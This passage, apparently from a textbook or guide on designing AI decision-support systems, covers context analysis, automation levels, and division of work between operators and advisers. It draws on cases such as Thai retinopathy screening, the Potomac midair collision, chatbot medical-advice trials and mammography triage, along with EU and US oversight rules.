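Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), found that the model was 94.7 percent accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease in 7,651 patients whom Thai clinics screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The clinics referred 2,412 of these patients, some of them because their photographs were too poor to grade. A patient referred for that reason loses a day's wages, which the accuracy figure does not include.

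Rejecting poor photographs made sense, since blur can hide disease. But the threshold depended on conditions that many clinics lacked, and each rejection burdened patients. If the designers had spent a few mornings in one clinic before choosing a threshold, they would probably have noticed the bad light, the queue and the slow connection.

### Studying the work before building

The simplest method is for the designer to watch people do the work where and when they normally do it, and note what they look at, whom they ask and what they write on scraps of paper. This reveals shortcuts that people leave out when they describe their work, because they tend to give the official procedure. However, people may behave differently when watched, and the designer will rarely be there for an emergency.

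Hierarchical task analysis gives the observations a structure. The analyst starts from a goal, divides it into smaller goals and adds a plan that specifies when to pursue each one. For a doctor treating a chest infection, part of the result might look like this:

1. Decide whether the patient needs an antibiotic. If not, stop.
2. Find out what else the patient takes.
   - Read the list in the record.
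   - Ask the patient.
   - If the two disagree, phone the pharmacy or the other clinic.
3. Choose a drug and a dose. If the drug conflicts with another one, choose again.

The plans are a good place to look for context because every "if" in them depends on a fact that somebody has to obtain. In this example, the designer learns that the record is only one of three sources and that doctors already have a way to handle its errors.

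The SafeTeam Consortium, a European research project, built *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) around this method. The guide is for aviation designers with little or no training in human factors. They model the existing system and its tasks, divide the work between people and automation, and then assess the risks of their proposal. The consortium aims for 80 percent of the results at 20 percent of the cost. It also gives a good reason to start with existing work: designers who do not understand what people contribute to safety are likely to underestimate it, and may then find that a machine cannot simply take a person's place.

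A task analysis mostly describes how people work now, so it is less useful if the adviser will change the work or if something happens that no procedure covers. Cognitive work analysis, which Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed largely from research on industrial process control, begins with what the work has to achieve and what limits it. In Vicente's version, the analyst examines the purposes and physical limits of the workplace, the tasks, the strategies people can use for them, how people share the work, and the skills they need. At a Thai eye clinic, the analyst would consider both the aim of finding disease early and the aim of sparing patients a second journey, and trace both to the equipment they depend on, such as a lamp and a router. The analysis is thorough but slow, and a team with three weeks may learn more from observation and a simple task analysis.

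Routine work seldom calls on everything an expert knows, so designers also interview people about hard cases. In the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed in the 1980s, the interviewer asks for one real incident in which the person's experience mattered. They go through it several times, first as a story and then as a timeline of decisions. The interviewer then asks about each decision, such as what the person noticed, what a newcomer would have missed, and what the person would have done if the patient had been 80. The answers may include cues that aren't in any database, such as a patient's hesitation over a question about tablets. People misremember, and those who know how a case ended tend to remember it as clearer than it was, so the designer should collect several cases and compare them with the records.

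### A context inventory

The designer can collect the results in a context inventory with three columns: what the system can sense, what only the operator knows, and what neither knows. The example below is for the Thai eye clinics. Some entries come from the field study and others are plausible additions.

| Subject | The system can sense | Only the nurse knows | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|
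| The photograph | Its sharpness and brightness | That the room is badly lit, or that the patient kept blinking | Whether another attempt today would give a better picture |
| The eye | Signs of disease in a clear photograph | That earlier photographs of this patient also came out dark | What the blurred part of the picture hides |
| The patient | Only what the clinic enters | How far the patient has travelled and whether they can take another day off | Whether the patient will go to the specialist |
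| The clinic | How long each upload takes | How many people are waiting, and since when | When the connection will improve |

For each entry in the first column, the designer should record how accurate the information is and how quickly it goes out of date. For each entry in the second, the designer can either have the system ask the nurse for the fact or leave the decision that depends on it to the nurse. Asking takes time, and a twenty-question form would slow a queue that is already too long. There are also some facts the system should not collect, even when they would improve the advice.

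Entries in the third column need a plan that works without the missing fact. Nobody knows what a blurred picture hides, so someone has to look again, but the patient may not have to travel. The clinic could send the photograph to the ophthalmologist, as it did before the system arrived. Entries can also move between columns. For instance, if the software checked the picture while the patient was still in the chair, the nurse would find out at once whether a second attempt helped.

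### Two views of context

Listing context in an inventory means treating it as a set of facts. The computer scientist Anind Dey took this view in 2001, when he defined context as any information that characterises the situation of a person, place or object relevant to the interaction between a user and an application. He called a system context-aware if it uses context to provide information or services relevant to the user's task. On this view, the designer's job is to choose the facts, find a source for each and keep them up to date.

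For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman filmed people using a photocopier with a computerised help system, which displayed instructions according to the plan its designers assumed the user was following. The machine could detect only actions that changed its own state, such as pressing a button or opening a cover. It could not detect the users' conversation, from which anyone in the room could tell that they were confused. If a mistaken action looked like a correct one, the machine displayed the next instruction and the users went further astray. Suchman concluded that people work out what to do as they go along, using whatever the situation offers, rather than simply carrying out plans.

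In 2004, the computer scientist Paul Dourish argued that people establish what is relevant through an activity itself, so context is not a stable set of facts surrounding the activity. In the drug alert example, the record may list simvastatin as a current medicine, although the patient takes it only when they remember, or stopped for a week because their legs ached. The doctor and patient work out in conversation what "still takes it" means for today's prescription. The price of the alternative antibiotic becomes part of the context only when the patient says they cannot afford it.

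Dey's view implies a field for current medicines, with a date and a source. Suchman's and Dourish's work implies that the alert should display the facts it relies on, let the doctor correct them, and change its advice accordingly. These requirements are compatible, and how much weight each should get depends largely on how much time the user has. A collision warning leaves no time for discussion, so its designers have to encode the context in advance, whereas an adviser that works through conversation can settle much of it with the user as they talk. Dourish's argument also implies that no inventory of context is ever complete. When operators reject advice, their reasons are a good source of missing entries.

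### Filtering information in the cockpit

On 4 November 2010 an engine of Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, broke apart soon after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged many of the aircraft's systems. For more than 90 minutes the crew worked through a huge number of alerts and the actions listed for each. The alerting system often directed them to repeat actions, while a fuel leak made the aircraft increasingly unbalanced. They eventually set the lists aside, worked out what still functioned, and landed safely. In their NASA report *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017) use the case to argue for advice that adapts to the situation.

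They describe four kinds of context that a cockpit system could use:

- **The flight and the aircraft:** the phase of flight, altitude, failed equipment and the limits of what the aircraft can do.
- **The surroundings:** weather, terrain and runway conditions, but also smoke or fumes on board.
- **Rules:** company procedures and regulations, such as the criteria for a stable approach to landing.
- **The pilots:** their workload, fatigue and experience.

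With such information, a system could remove the branches of an emergency checklist that do not apply. It could also alert pilots to limits they cannot feel. When Captain Sullenberger landed US Airways Flight 1549 on the Hudson River in 2009, he had no warning that the aircraft's systems were restricting how far he could raise the nose.

A system that selects information by context also withholds information, and pilots may not realise what is missing. Some alerting systems suppress even engine-failure warnings during the busiest phases of flight, to avoid distracting the crew. Timing matters too, because planning with out-of-date weather or airport data can be hazardous, and information that arrives too early can lead pilots to settle on an explanation too soon. Mosier and colleagues also warn that decision aids often present only what someone has judged "necessary", which makes it hard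 for pilots to check whether the advice is correct. They want designers to show pilots what the systems cannot detect, such as birds or large animals on a runway.

Their report reviews other people's research and partly proposes systems that did not yet exist. One such system would sense a pilot's fatigue and adjust the display to it, which would add another filter that could go wrong. But simple filtering rules pose the same danger, including one in the collision avoidance device that airliners already carry.

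### Why advisories stop near the ground

On the night of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 64 people on the jet and the three in the helicopter died. The main account is *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

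The jet carried TCAS, which also issued the advisories at Überlingen. About 20 seconds before the collision, its crew heard "Traffic, traffic", with no indication of where the traffic was. Their airline had trained them not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and they were busy with the landing. A resolution advisory would normally have followed as the aircraft converged, but TCAS suppresses all resolution advisories when its own aircraft is below 900 feet above the ground and descending, or below 1,100 feet and climbing.

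Engineers introduced these limits because aircraft waiting on the ground to depart were triggering resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. They had few ways to prevent this with the technology of the time, so they switched off the advisories near the ground. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, calls the limits a trade-off to minimise nuisance alerts. An instruction to descend is also of little use just above the ground, and the device stops giving it slightly earlier than the other advisories.

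The device therefore used height as a proxy for a more important fact, whether the other aircraft was flying. Newer transponders can transmit that fact directly, which moves it from the last column of a context inventory to the first. But nobody adjusted the limits, and the device went on treating a helicopter flying near the airport like a parked airliner.

The NTSB concluded that the device worked as designed but could not prevent the collision, partly because of these limits. The crew would probably have obeyed a resolution advisory, given their training, and that might have saved them. The investigators simulated the accident with ACAS Xa, the newer avoidance system. It gave the traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier, but it has the same height limits and issued no resolution advisory. When they lowered the limit to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90 percent.

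The board recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, study whether it can safely lower the limits in ACAS Xa, and require the change if it can. The board was right to ask for a study first, because a simulation of one accident cannot show how many needless advisories a lower limit would cause on thousands of ordinary landings. Controllers' own warning system shows the risk of needless alerts. In the half hour before the collision, its alarm was audible during 18 of the controller's radio transmissions, and researchers estimate that 81 to 87 percent of such alerts are a nuisance.

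The helicopter's crew lacked useful warning for a different reason. They had tablets with an application that, in a simulation, produced an alert 48 seconds before the collision. But pilots usually strapped the tablets to their thighs, below their normal view of the instruments, and the sound did not reach their helmets. At low altitude, at night and in night-vision goggles, the crew were unlikely to be looking at them. The investigators also interviewed three pilots from the same battalion, who had assumed that the published route heights kept them clear of airliners. But a helicopter at the maximum height over the eastern shoreline was only about 75 feet below a jet approaching that runway. Interviewing pilots before the accident could have revealed this assumption, which no sensor would have detected.

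### What people leave out when they consult a chatbot

Conversational advisers depend heavily on what the user tells them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information gets lost in the exchange. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, often an internet search.

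The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose correctly in fewer than 44.2 percent. Those using the models chose no better than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

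The transcripts make it possible to locate the losses:

| Point in the process | Cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model receives the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| The model mentions the condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
| The participant gives a final answer | Below 34.5% |

So roughly 26 percentage points were lost before the model had named a relevant condition, and at least 34 more between its reply and the participant's answer. The first loss arose partly because participants left out details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Bangor University's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that people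 often did not know what to tell the model.

The models also mishandled what participants told them. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Participants were then only slightly better than chance at picking out the models' good suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct, and 38.7 percent of the conditions in participants' final answers were correct.

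The participants were not ill. They worked from a written description, which may have made the symptoms easier to report but made it harder to sense which ones mattered. The models date from 2024, and today's are much stronger. However, the old models already identified a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases when they had the whole scenario, so more medical knowledge could add little there. Newer models could help much more by drawing out missing facts and making the important suggestion stand out, but only tests with people can establish whether they do. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models simulating patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

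### When to ask, assume or decline

Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important, and Bean and colleagues argue that an AI system advising patients needs similar skills. But a model that asks about everything would exhaust people. A rough test is to ask when

*q* × *L* > *c*.

Here *q* is the probability that the missing fact differs from what the model would assume, *L* is the harm that wrong advice would then do, and *c* is the burden of asking. Suppose that one medication list in ten is out of date, that needlessly changing an antibiotic takes ten minutes of work, and that a question takes 15 seconds. The expected loss from not asking is one minute, so the model should ask whether the patient still takes simvastatin. If only one list in a hundred were out of date, the expected loss would be 6 seconds, and the model could state its assumption and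 carry on. With a possible brain haemorrhage, *L* is so large that even a small *q* justifies asking. Designers can't put exact numbers on most harms, but the comparison still helps them decide which questions should come first.

The test applies only if the person can answer. Asking a specific question, such as whether the headache reached its worst within a minute, is more useful than asking for more details, because the person may not know which details matter. In a possible emergency, the model should give the safe advice before it asks anything, because waiting for an answer could do harm.

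Stating an assumption works well when the fact is probably true, a mistake would do little harm, and the person is likely to notice the mistake. "This assumes that the patient still takes simvastatin" meets those conditions for a doctor with the patient in the room. Stating an assumption works less well for members of the public, who may not recognise a wrong one. People who could barely tell the models' good suggestions from the bad ones would probably miss some wrong assumptions too.

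A model should decline to give specific advice when a missing fact could change a serious decision and neither the model nor the person can supply it. For example, nobody can rule out a heart attack from a typed description of chest pain. The model should then name the examination that would settle the question and how soon the person needs it. Declining also burdens people, as it did the Thai patients whose photographs were rejected, so the designer should find out where people go after a refusal and whether they can get there.

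## Deciding what the person does and who has the last word

A context inventory gives the designer a first idea of how to divide the work between the operator and the system, but several divisions are still possible. An advisory system for doctors can propose a treatment before the doctor has thought about the case, or it can wait until the doctor has chosen one and then comment on it. Both versions may contain the same medical knowledge, but the doctor does different work and makes different mistakes with each.

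### Five roles for an adviser

| Role | Example in a clinic | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies information | Shows the patient's medicines and kidney function beside the order | People decide well once they have the facts | They overlook the fact that matters |
| Recommends first | Proposes an antibiotic before the doctor has chosen one | There are too many options to search by hand | People stop looking for alternatives |
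| Criticises a plan | Comments on the order the doctor has entered | People are competent but make slips | They take silence as approval |
| Acts as a second reader | Assesses the same scan as the radiologist | A missed case does great harm, and the two readers tend to make different mistakes | Both miss the same thing, or nobody knows how to settle a disagreement |
| Sorts cases by risk | Sends some scans to one radiologist and others to two | There are many cases and most are normal | A dangerous case gets a low score and little attention |

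The roles differ partly in timing. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) describes two common workflows. In a sequential one, the clinician assesses the case, then sees the system's output and makes a final decision. In a concurrent one, the output is available from the start. A critic has to work sequentially because it needs a plan to comment on. A second reader can work either way, but a radiologist who has already seen the software's reading no longer gives an independent opinion.

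According to DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, critics suit open-ended work where giving the software complete knowledge is impractical, and they suit people who are unwilling to hand over the decision. A critic that detects only the ten most common errors may still be useful, whereas a recommender with the same gaps would sometimes propose a bad plan.

Most products combine roles. Prescribing software supplies information when it lists a patient's medicines and acts as a critic when it flags a problem with an order, so the designer has to choose a role for each task rather than for the whole product.

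### Stages and levels of automation

Human-factors researchers often describe these choices with a model that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. Prescribing software that retrieves the medication list and finds a drug interaction automates much of the first two stages. If it also suggests another antibiotic, it automates part of the third, and the doctor still carries out the fourth.

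The model describes the degree of automation on a ten-level scale that Sheridan helped devise in the 1970s. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers all the options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 up, the computer acts first, and the person learns progressively less about what it did. Advisory automation covers levels 2 to 4, and level 5 is borderline.

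The scale would be most useful if it predicted results. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that with more automation, people did routine work better and with less effort but coped worse when the automation failed. They were most likely to cope worse when the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that this applies to complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments included participants who were not students, and one of those four gave military personnel tasks outside their expertise. They added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator. In these five studies, most correlations between the degree of automation and performance, workload or awareness of the situation were zero. More automation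 went with worse routine performance in one study and better in another. The nuclear operators were more aware of the situation with more automation, although the prediction was that they would be less aware.

A zero may hide a real effect, because the scoring method counted only statistically significant differences and experiments with professionals tend to be small. Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about the method themselves, but they report that practitioners have given up on the levels. Several airlines wrote policies around a fixed hierarchy of automation and later dropped it, because pilots combine autopilot, autothrottle and other functions in ways that do not form a single scale. At a workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

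The computer scientist Matthew Johnson and colleagues raise a different objection in *Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools* (2018). A level such as "Level 4" describes how much the machine does, but doesn't specify what the person and the machine need from each other while they work, which a designer has to know. In Johnson's method, the designer identifies what the person must be able to observe, predict and direct in each task. For example, a pilot who receives a suggested route needs to see which weather forecast it depends on and be able to change the limits behind it.

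Jamieson and Skraaning were responding to David Kaber's defence of the levels. Kaber accepts that the evidence is inconsistent, but he finds the levels handy, wants finer versions, and would keep them until researchers have something better. The car industry has adopted its own scale for automated driving. For advisory automation, the four stages are still useful as a list of decisions to make, because a designer who goes through them will at least notice when a product starts choosing actions. To find out how well people will perform with a particular design, the designer has to test it.

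### People as assistants to an expert system

Many early expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists, controlled the whole consultation. The user supplied the data the program requested, then accepted or rejected its solution. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods observed that designers had made the person an interface between the machine and the world, responsible for gathering data and filtering out bad answers.

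In *Human Interaction with an "Intelligent" Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied technicians with different amounts of experience as they used an expert system to find faults of varying difficulty in electromechanical equipment. The designers assumed that technicians would simply carry out the system's requests for measurements. In practice, the instructions left out details, unusual conditions arose, technicians had to recover from their own errors, and some faults were beyond what the program could diagnose. To reach a diagnosis, the technicians needed considerable knowledge of their own and had to take an active part.

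The study followed only one design in use, so it shows how that arrangement breaks down but not how much better another would be. Any adviser that reduces people to typing in answers may cause them to lose track of the problem just when they need to take it over. Woods gives the example of a circuit-layout program that leaves five wires unconnected for the engineer to fix. The engineer does not know why the program placed the other parts where it did, so has to rethink the whole layout.

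### A flight planner with a bad suggestion

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, compared three ways of dividing route planning between pilots and a computer. They randomly assigned ten airline pilots to each of three versions of a program for rerouting aircraft around bad weather. In the first, pilots sketched routes on a map and the computer calculated the fuel and arrival times. In the second, pilots could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The third had all these tools, and the computer also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

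One of the four test flights, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, exposed a flaw in the program. The computer treated weather forecasts as certain, so the route it suggested by default passed between two severe thunderstorms that could merge.

| Version | Pilots who took the computer's route around the first storm, which was acceptable | Pilots who took the poor route to San Antonio |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
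| Suggestions on request | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestions | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The difference between one pilot and four could easily be due to chance. The first column is stronger evidence that suggestions change how people plan. Pilots who sketched their own routes had to zoom in and choose each leg, and could see how close one leg came to the storm. Six of these pilots chose a path farther away. Most of the others looked at the computer's route on a national map and decided it was fine.

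The pilots who took the computer's poor route had checked it first. Nine out of ten pilots given automatic suggestions worked out routes in more than one direction. Several planned the better western route, noticed moderate turbulence near its end, rejected it for that reason alone and went back to the computer's suggestion. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. Telling such pilots to check the computer's work would therefore not have helped much.

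Pilots without suggestions made other mistakes. On another flight, four of these ten pilots flew south into headwinds, using about 3 percent more fuel and taking 8 minutes longer, while 19 of the 20 pilots with access to suggestions went north. On the way to San Antonio, one pilot who sketched his own route went around the entire storm and used 24 percent more fuel than the reasonable route required. A version that offered contrasting routes and marked where a small forecast error would matter might combine the advantages of both approaches, but the experiment did not test one.

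### A critic for blood tests

Before a transfusion, a medical technologist tests the patient's blood against a panel of sample cells to identify antibodies that could attack the donor's blood. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) tested a program that checks this work for errors. The technologist marks on the screen which antibodies the results rule out, and the program interrupts if a mark contradicts the results or the technologist skips a necessary check. Across four cases, the group using the program misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases than the group without it (p < 0.000005).

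The fuller account, Guerlain and colleagues' *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (1999), separates the cases by how well the critiquing program could handle them. On the three it could handle, nobody using the program made a wrong diagnosis, while a third or more of those working without it did. On the fourth, which the program's knowledge did not cover, the error rate was about 19 percent with the program and 50 percent without it.

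The fourth result contrasts with the flight planner, whose worst suggestion drew some pilots towards a poor route. When a critic is incomplete, technologists still make their own diagnosis and lose only some of the comments. But these technologists also used a checklist, which may account for part of the improvement, and nobody has tested the flight planner and the critic on the same task. A critic also needs the person to enter a plan in a form that software can read. Technologists already marked up their results, but doctors may never enter their reasons for a prescription.

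### Who should judge first

If suggestions narrow people's thinking, designers could ask people to record their own judgement before they see any advice. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional reading of an X-ray first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

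*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. Clinicians and a language model assessed the same diagnostic cases separately, and the model then wrote a comparison showing where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85 percent when the model gave its opinion first and 82 percent when they went first, compared with 75 percent using conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. The written comparison may have made the order less important, because clinicians had to deal with the disagreement either way, but the trial did not test this.

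Asking people to judge a case before they see the system's advice makes most sense when they are about as accurate as the system and tend to make different errors. It adds time to every case, and when the system is much more accurate, it can make people stick to a wrong first impression.

### Sorting mammograms by risk

Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. A trial of about 106,000 women compared this practice with one in which software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the examinations with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The software also advised the radiologists by marking suspicious areas on higher-risk images.

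The final results appeared in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026). Screening detected 80.5 percent of the cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and the rate of false alarms did not rise. With AI, 12 percent fewer cancers were diagnosed between screenings. That difference could be due to chance, but the result was enough to establish that the new arrangement was not worse. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

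This trial is much stronger evidence than the laboratory studies because the radiologists were screening real patients and the researchers followed the women afterwards. It supports the arrangement as a whole but cannot separate the effect of sorting from the effect of the marks. It also does not show that the software could clear the low-risk mammograms alone, because every mammogram was still read by at least one radiologist.

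### The case against a person in every decision

Most designers of medical AI leave every final decision to a clinician. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* argues instead for letting AI decide some cases alone. The best-known evidence for this view is a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), which covers 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

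For a designer, the average matters less than whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone. Combining the two gave better results than either alone when the person was more accurate, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Combining them also tended to worsen results on decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis, and to improve them on tasks like writing, although that improvement was not statistically significant.

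A short calculation explains why good systems make review harder. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *a* the share of right recommendations that the reviewer rejects, and *b* the share of wrong ones that they reject. Let *k* be the harm of accepting a wrong recommendation divided by the harm of rejecting a right one. If rejecting a wrong recommendation leads to a good decision, review improves on automatic acceptance when

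*b* / *a* > *p* / ((1 − *p*) × *k*).

If the harms are equal, the ratio *b* / *a* must exceed 9 when the system is right 90 percent of the time and 99 when it is right 99 percent of the time, which few people could achieve. But if accepting wrong advice does 20 times as much harm, a ratio of 5 is enough even at 99 percent. Review is therefore most worthwhile where the system's errors are dangerous and the reviewer can recognise them, perhaps by knowing something the system cannot sense.

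Vaccaro's results are limited evidence for removing people. In most of the experiments, a person saw the AI's answer and then decided. Very few divided the work so that the person and the AI each did what they were better at. Many used short tasks with all the facts supplied in writing. In a clinic, the person often supplies the facts, and the British chatbot experiment showed how much information can be lost when they do.

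Newer studies have found similar but less consistent results. Goh and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), gave 50 doctors written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, while the model alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In Everett's trial the model alone scored 90 percent, which was not significantly better than the clinicians who worked with it, so a better-designed exchange seems to close much of the gap. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), ran an experiment in which showing radiologists AI predictions had no benefit on average. They concluded that it would usually be better to assign each case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have one assist the other.

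In these studies, adding a person did harm when the AI was the better of the two. Models have improved greatly since most of the studies were done, so this is now more often the case, which is a good reason to stop treating a person's approval as a safeguard in itself. A hospital that wants to let software decide some cases alone still needs local evidence that the software outperforms its staff on those cases, a way to recognise them beforehand, and people who check a sample of the results. The mammography trial took a middle course by removing the second reader only from the cases that needed one least.

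### Responsibility and the power to refuse

A person who keeps the final decision needs to be able to exercise that authority in practice. Woods calls the usual failure a double bind of responsibility and authority. The person is responsible for the outcome and can in principle override the machine, but in practice can only accept or reject its solution. Some people respond by finding reasons to reject every solution, while others never override the machine because the consequences for them would be too serious if the override turned out badly. By contrast, when a doctor refers a patient to a specialist, the specialist normally takes over both the decision and the responsibility for it.

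An operator can refuse advice only if they have time to check it. A doctor with 40 prepared prescriptions and ten minutes has 15 seconds for each, which is enough to sign but not to check. The operator also needs the facts behind the advice and some knowledge of when the system fails, which is hard to keep up without practice. They need another course of action and an employer who will not punish a reasonable refusal. If several sources of advice can conflict, as they did for the pilots at Überlingen, someone has to decide beforehand which one prevails.

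The law has not caught up with the last of these conditions. In September 2026 California's governor vetoed a bill on protection for clinicians who override decision-support software and on responsibility when they do not, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). Other new legislation in the state kept professional judgement with clinicians. They therefore hold the duty to judge without the specific protection for disagreeing. The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, published a framework a month later on how the various parties should share responsibility for AI's decisions and failures, as reported by Muoio (2026), in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*

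Another way out of the double bind is to transfer responsibility along with authority. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a US policy group, under which a state would license a company to treat patients through AI without a human supervising each case. The company would have the same kind of relationship with its patients as any other provider. This resembles a referral, but the bill's test of competence is weak because a company would automatically get a provisional licence on its own sworn statement if the state did not decide within 90 days. Earlier versions failed to pass in Idaho and Iowa.

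### Where advice becomes prepared action

Software that recommends an antibiotic can easily go on to fill in the prescription. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose a five-level scale that distinguishes these two actions. The examples below apply the scale to the hypothetical patient whose record lists simvastatin.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
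| A0 | Informational support | The software shows the medication list and the known interactions. |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | It recommends a different antibiotic. |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares the new prescription, and the doctor authorises it. |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It changes the prescription itself, within limits the hospital has set. |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It manages the treatment over several days and adapts its plan. |

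Between A1 and A2, the software goes from giving advice to preparing the order. At A1 the doctor has to write the order, and so has to look at least briefly at the drug and dose. At A2 the doctor can release the order with a click, so Liu and Liu require explicit and informed authorisation for the particular case. The second important boundary is between A2 and A3, where the software begins to act without anyone approving that case at the time.

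The levels apply to a specific action in a specific workflow, so one product can be at A1 for antibiotics and at A2 for repeat prescriptions. For each action, the hospital would record what the software may do, under which conditions, and the evidence that justifies this. It would withdraw or reduce the permission if those conditions no longer held. Liu and Liu do not treat a higher level as progress, and they leave it to independent studies to test whether different people would classify the same system the same way. The objections to the older levels largely do not apply to their scale, because it records permissions and does not predict performance.

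A draft law in Utah classifies systems slightly differently. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), an "assistive" system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides, a "directive" system acts before review under an approved written protocol, and an "integrated autonomous" system treats patients without meaningful review. The assistive class would apparently include both a suggestion and a prescription that is ready to sign. The draft compensates by defining meaningful review as a provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Approving a batch of 40 prescriptions unread would not meet that definition. The state published the draft in November 2026 for its 2027 legislative session and is still inviting comments.

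### What European and US rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires a real ability to intervene, so a hospital that gives its doctors 15 seconds per case could have trouble complying even if they sign everything. The article does not require someone to approve every output, except under a special rule for biometric identification.

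These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems in listed areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. The set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

In the United States, the main question is whether decision-support software counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four conditions:

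1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The mammography system and the Thai eye-screening system would fail the first condition. A drug-interaction alert that shows its sources can meet all four, while software that advises patients directly fails the third. The FDA's current guidance is not legally binding. Its January 2026 revision relaxed the agency's approach to software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is medically appropriate. The fourth condition remains the hardest for language models to meet, because a fluent explanation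 may not be the actual basis for a recommendation. Whether software meets it also depends on the work, since a doctor in an emergency may have no time to review the reasons, however clearly the software displays them.

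## Setting the threshold for giving an alert

Software that warns doctors typically gives each case a score, such as the probability of a harmful drug interaction, and issues an alert when the score passes a threshold. The doctor makes the final decision, but someone has to choose how high the score must be before the software interrupts. Lowering the threshold catches more problems but produces more needless alerts. The best threshold for the software alone can be wrong for the software and the doctor together, because doctors respond differently to a system that interrupts twice a week than to one that interrupts every few minutes.

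### Hits, misses and false alarms

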